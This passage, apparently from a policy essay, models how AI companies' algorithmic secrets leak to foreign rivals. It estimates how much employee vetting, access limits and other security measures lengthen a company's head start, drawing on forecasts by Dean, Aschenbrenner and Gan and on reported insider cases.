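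One protective measure can also reduce the benefit of another. The economist Chang, whose paper responds to theirs, found that some health investments may become substitutes if the conditions under which they support one another fail. Something similar happens when two security measures catch the same people. Suppose software on employees' computers already catches four in five insiders who try to take the recipe. The head start is then 30 months, and vetting that stops half of the remaining thieves adds 4.3 months instead of 6.8. A company with good monitoring that lets staff talk freely would probably gain more from briefings than from stricter screening.

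### Thieves choose their secrets

The table uses the same rate of insider theft for both secrets, which is unrealistic. Without an insider, the rival would get the compact idea after 4.8 months on average and the recipe after 40. Stealing the recipe would therefore save the rival about eight times as much time, so a sensible intelligence service would target recipes.

Even without such targeting, averages can make insiders look like a minor problem when they aren't. Suppose a company has nine compact ideas and one recipe. Only about 21% of its secrets would reach the rival through an insider first, but vetting that stopped all insider theft would gain 32 months across the ten secrets, 25 of them from the recipe. With a two-year shelf life, the recipe's share of the gain drops to a little under half, which is still large for one secret in ten.

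If the intelligence service concentrates on the recipe and doubles the rate of theft to 1.0 a year, the head start without vetting falls to 9.2 months. Stopping half of the theft then adds 5.8 months, slightly less than before, because so many thieves remain. Stopping all of it adds 31 months. Targeting therefore strengthens the case for vetting mainly when the vetting is very good.

Even a secret that fits in a sentence can be worth guarding from insiders while nobody outside knows it exists. Before a company announces a new capability, the rediscovery rate for the compact idea behind it might be 0.2 instead of 1.0, and papers and products might reveal nothing. At those rates, the head start would be 7.1 months. Halving insider theft would add 1.2 months, and stopping it completely would add 2.9.

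The model also treats all leaks as equal, but a thief may bring a rival the complete code while a conversation brings only part of the recipe. If talk about the recipe never gives the rival enough to use, removing it from the total makes the head start 17 months, and halving insider theft then adds 9.5 months instead of 6.8. However, fragments might help the rival's own researchers. If they double the rate of rediscovery to 0.2, the result is the same as in the original table. The distinction hardly matters for the compact idea, because one conversation may reveal all of it.

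### Where a blocked thief goes

A rival that cannot recruit an insider may try something else. If a fraction *s* of the thefts that vetting prevents come back as successful intrusions, the head start becomes

1/(*L* − *ev*(1 − *s*)).

Suppose vetting blocks half of insider theft of the recipe, but half of the blocked thefts happen anyway through substitution. The head start then rises from 15 months to about 18, compared with 22 without substitution. If every blocked theft is replaced, vetting doesn't lengthen the head start.

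Nobody has studied how spies respond when AI companies tighten their vetting. A loose analogy comes from people who search software for security flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms access to a frontier AI model that could search their code. Outside researchers who had been searching these firms' code went on to report about half as many flaws there. They moved to code the model had not reached rather than giving up.

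A spy whose recruit fails a background check might likewise move to another company, or to somebody the company does not vet. But switching from recruiting to hacking is harder than searching different code, which takes little more than choosing a new target. An officer who is good at befriending engineers can't quickly become a hacker. A large intelligence service may also be trying every method already, in which case blocking one might not make it use the others more, and *s* could be close to zero.

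Some of the alternatives look cheap. Dean (2025) thought in *Security Forecast* that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a leading American company. A rival with more money can offer an employee a job. Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to someone with all the secrets in their head. If that person takes the job but no files, the rival gets the secrets without a theft, and a clearance investigator would have found nothing to object to.

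Substitution is a weaker objection to measures that work against several channels at once. If only 30 people know the recipe, a spy has fewer employees to recruit, a hacker has fewer accounts worth breaking into, and a rival has fewer people to hire.

### Several owners

A company's own vetting protects a secret less when other companies also know it. Suppose two more American companies have the recipe, and each leaks it to the same foreign rival through talk, intrusion and insiders at the rates in the table. Rediscovery still adds only 0.1, because the rival's own research doesn't depend on how many American companies know the recipe. The total leak rate is then 2.2, and the head start is 5.5 months.

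If one of the three companies halves its insider theft, the head start grows by 0.7 months, compared with 6.8 months from the same vetting when that company was the only owner. If all three halve their insider theft, the head start grows by 2.8 months. Each company would pay the full cost of its own vetting for about a quarter of the joint gain, and its two competitors would share the benefit without paying for it.

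Aschenbrenner called security a tragedy of the commons for a similar reason. A 10% slowdown could hurt a company competing with other American laboratories, even if the country would benefit from every laboratory accepting it. This is a fairly good argument for a common standard. It is also an argument for starting with the least careful company, because a spy can choose where to apply. If the rate of insider theft is 2.0 at one company and 0.1 at each of the others, perfect vetting at the careful companies barely changes the total.

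### Who gets the secret

A developer has more rivals than the one in the model, and a government cares about some of them more than others. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports that xAI accused Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model, of copying confidential documents onto a personal system before he left for a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he did this on the day he received the last of about $7 million for his shares, and said the documents could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work.

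These were xAI's allegations, and the company had a strong incentive to put a high value on its secrets. But even if they were true, the secrets would have moved from one American company to another. Li is a Chinese national, so a vetter worried about Beijing would have looked closely at his ties to China, but the alleged destination was OpenAI.

One way to account for this is to weight each rival's possession of the secret by the harm it would do. Suppose a domestic competitor would learn the recipe at a rate of 2.0 a year, almost entirely through job moves and talk, and a foreign rival would learn it at the table's rate of 0.8. Over a two-year shelf life, the domestic competitor would have the recipe for about 18 months on average and the foreign rival for 12. Vetting that halves insider theft for the foreign rival would shorten that rival's possession by 2.6 months and leave the domestic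 competitor's unchanged. If a company considers a month of possession by either rival equally harmful, vetting removes about 9% of the total harm. If a government considers a month of foreign possession ten times as harmful as a month of domestic possession, vetting removes 19%.

The tenfold weight, like the leak rates, is invented, and people will disagree about it for political reasons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether the spread of generally useful insights is good or bad for society, which they call highly contested. A customer loses nothing when a product gets cheaper because two companies know the same method.

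A government should give domestic leaks some weight, because the foreign rival's expected wait fell from 15 months to 5.5 when three companies held the recipe instead of one. The rival may not need to do its own stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the chips or engineers to use an insight could sell it to someone who has them.

### What forecasters expected

Dean made the most detailed public forecast of the theft of AI secrets. He wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027. The forecast includes numbers for a fictional leading American company, some for dates that have now passed or nearly passed.

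Dean estimated how many employees were authorised to see more than a tenth of the company's most useful recent secrets, and how many of those were "compromised", meaning they were actively leaking to China as spies or under coercion. His estimates are 5 compromised out of 1,000 at the end of 2024, 10 out of 1,500 at the end of 2025, and 20 out of 2,000 at the end of 2026. The starting share of 0.5% is a guess, which he calls roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project.

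If he is right about the 20, insider theft is much more common than in the table, and vetting would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose each compromised employee knows a random tenth of the secrets, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 20 knows a particular secret is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If vetting removes half of them, the chance is still 65%. It falls to 19% only if vetting removes 18 of the 20.

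In Dean's scenario the spies eventually disappear, mostly because the company cuts the number of people with access. He expected that in April 2027, with access already down to 300 people, 1% of them would still be compromised. By December 2027 he expected 100 people to have access and none to be spies, after dismissals, strict separation of projects and the automation of much of the research. His forecast therefore supports limiting access more than it supports screening.

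He also polled about ten people at a security workshop. On average, they gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project had chosen its staff to avoid this. That is about one compromised person in 280, or 0.36%. Dean's own estimates for ordinary company staff are 0.5% at the end of 2024 and 1% at the end of 2026, so careful selection would remove between about 30% and 65% of insiders. The participants weren't asked how much selection helps, and ten people's guesses are weak evidence, but a reduction of one half is at least consistent with what some security professionals seem to think.

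### Checking the forecasts

Far fewer than 20 compromised employees are publicly known. The best-known case at OpenAI is Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty and is not charged with espionage. Even if a jury convicts him of bugging a conference room, he might not meet Dean's definition, which covers people who leak secrets they are allowed to see. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that he worked on the product team and that OpenAI says it has no indication he improperly accessed model weights or source code. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* adds that he was not authorised to attend meetings in the room.

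The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that there are few spies. If each spy has a 5% chance of being publicly exposed in a year, the chance that none is exposed is 36% with 20 spies and 77% with five. A year without exposures should therefore only about double the odds that there are five spies rather than 20.

Dean also predicted how well the companies would protect their secrets, using levels based on RAND's. He put the leading American company at level 1 at the end of 2024 and at level 2 at the end of both 2025 and 2026. At level 2, the company can reliably stop a lone professional hacker, but not a criminal group or a disloyal insider, from stealing a tenth of its ten most important kilobytes from the past month. Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on defending AI laboratories against hostile states, made a similar estimate in *Security*, a talk given that May.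 She thought most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but she was talking mainly about model weights, which are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets.

The evidence since then fits level 2 reasonably well. A company at level 3 should have been able to prevent the July 2026 intrusion into OpenAI's main code repository, though OpenAI's best secrets may still have been safe if the critical details were stored elsewhere, as the company says. Dean underestimated how much the companies would change. He thought significant changes to office and employee security were unlikely before 2027, but OpenAI had introduced its tents and biometric controls by July 2025.

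In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. By January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot had published methods for training reasoning models, the kind of breakthrough he was worried about. But there is good evidence that they worked out at least the central parts themselves, so the case doesn't support his prediction of a leak, even though Chinese companies have the method.

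He also quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was "getting nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. In the model, nightly downloads would mean a leak rate of 365 a year and a head start of one day. But OpenAI seems to have had its reasoning method for about 14 months before DeepSeek published a similar one. Andreessen could still be right if Chinese spies had the method and didn't share it with DeepSeek, but then the downloads would be much less useful than he implied.

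### A model of diffusion between countries

A more mathematical estimate comes from an economist studying agreements to pause AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower country that is six months behind a leader. The follower's capability grows through its own research and through the diffusion of the leader's knowledge:

follower's progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

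Gan sets *δ* at 0.106 a month, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Diffusion's contribution shrinks as the follower catches up, because it has less left to learn.

Gan's diffusion includes theft and every other way knowledge passes from the leader to the follower. Suppose insider theft makes up a quarter of it, as it does of the compact idea's leaks when rediscovery is excluded. Stopping all insider theft would then slow the follower's initial progress by about 20%. With the recipe's rates, insider theft would make up five-sevenths of diffusion, and stopping it would slow the follower's initial progress by 58%.

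These percentages look more precise than they are. Gan states that the 81% comes from the model and that nobody has directly measured it. The model assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan took both assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. So although Gan and Dean use quite different methods, their numbers partly come from the same people's judgement.

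Evidence from other industries gives only a rough idea of the total leak rate. Edwin Mansfield found that detailed information about new products and processes generally got out within about a year, which would imply a total rate of around 1.0, between the rates for the compact idea and the recipe. But he asked when information reached rivals in general, and a particular rival might have had to wait longer. The East German study estimated how much theft raised productivity, not how often secrets leaked.

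### The rates nobody has measured

No public study gives a leak rate for any of the five channels at an AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues declined to estimate the damage from stealing particular insights. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed as an open question which measures would help secure algorithmic secrets, and at what cost. They also thought people were probably neglecting the security of these secrets even more than that of model weights.

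Insider theft is hard to measure because companies do not know how many thefts they miss. Suppose a company tracks 20 secrets for a year and detects no insider theft. If it would have noticed every theft, it can be 95% confident that the theft rate for each secret is below about 0.15 a year. If it would have noticed only one theft in ten, the rate could be as high as 1.5. Given the recipe's other rates, insiders could account for up to a third of first arrivals in the first case and up to five-sixths in the second. The company would need to know what share of thefts it detects before it could conclude much from a year with no detected thefts.

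Detection is probably poor for short secrets. Dean assumed that a spy would need to get about one kilobyte a month out of the company, compared with two terabytes to steal a model's weights. He put the difference at a factor of about a million, but his figures give two billion. Software that flags large transfers would not detect a kilobyte.

A company could try to measure its leaks with "canary traps", pieces of deliberate misinformation that RAND suggests at level four. The company might put a slightly different false detail in each team's copy of a document, such as the wrong value for a training setting, and then watch for those details in rivals' reports. This would work only with rivals that publish, and the company's own researchers might waste weeks on a false value. It also wouldn't show whether a thief or a talkative colleague had passed the detail on.

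Intelligence agencies may be able to find out more. An American agency with a source inside a Chinese laboratory could learn how the laboratory got a particular method, and whether its staff were already close to finding it themselves. The agency would have good reasons not to publish its findings, but it could tell the companies which of their secrets had reached the laboratory and how.
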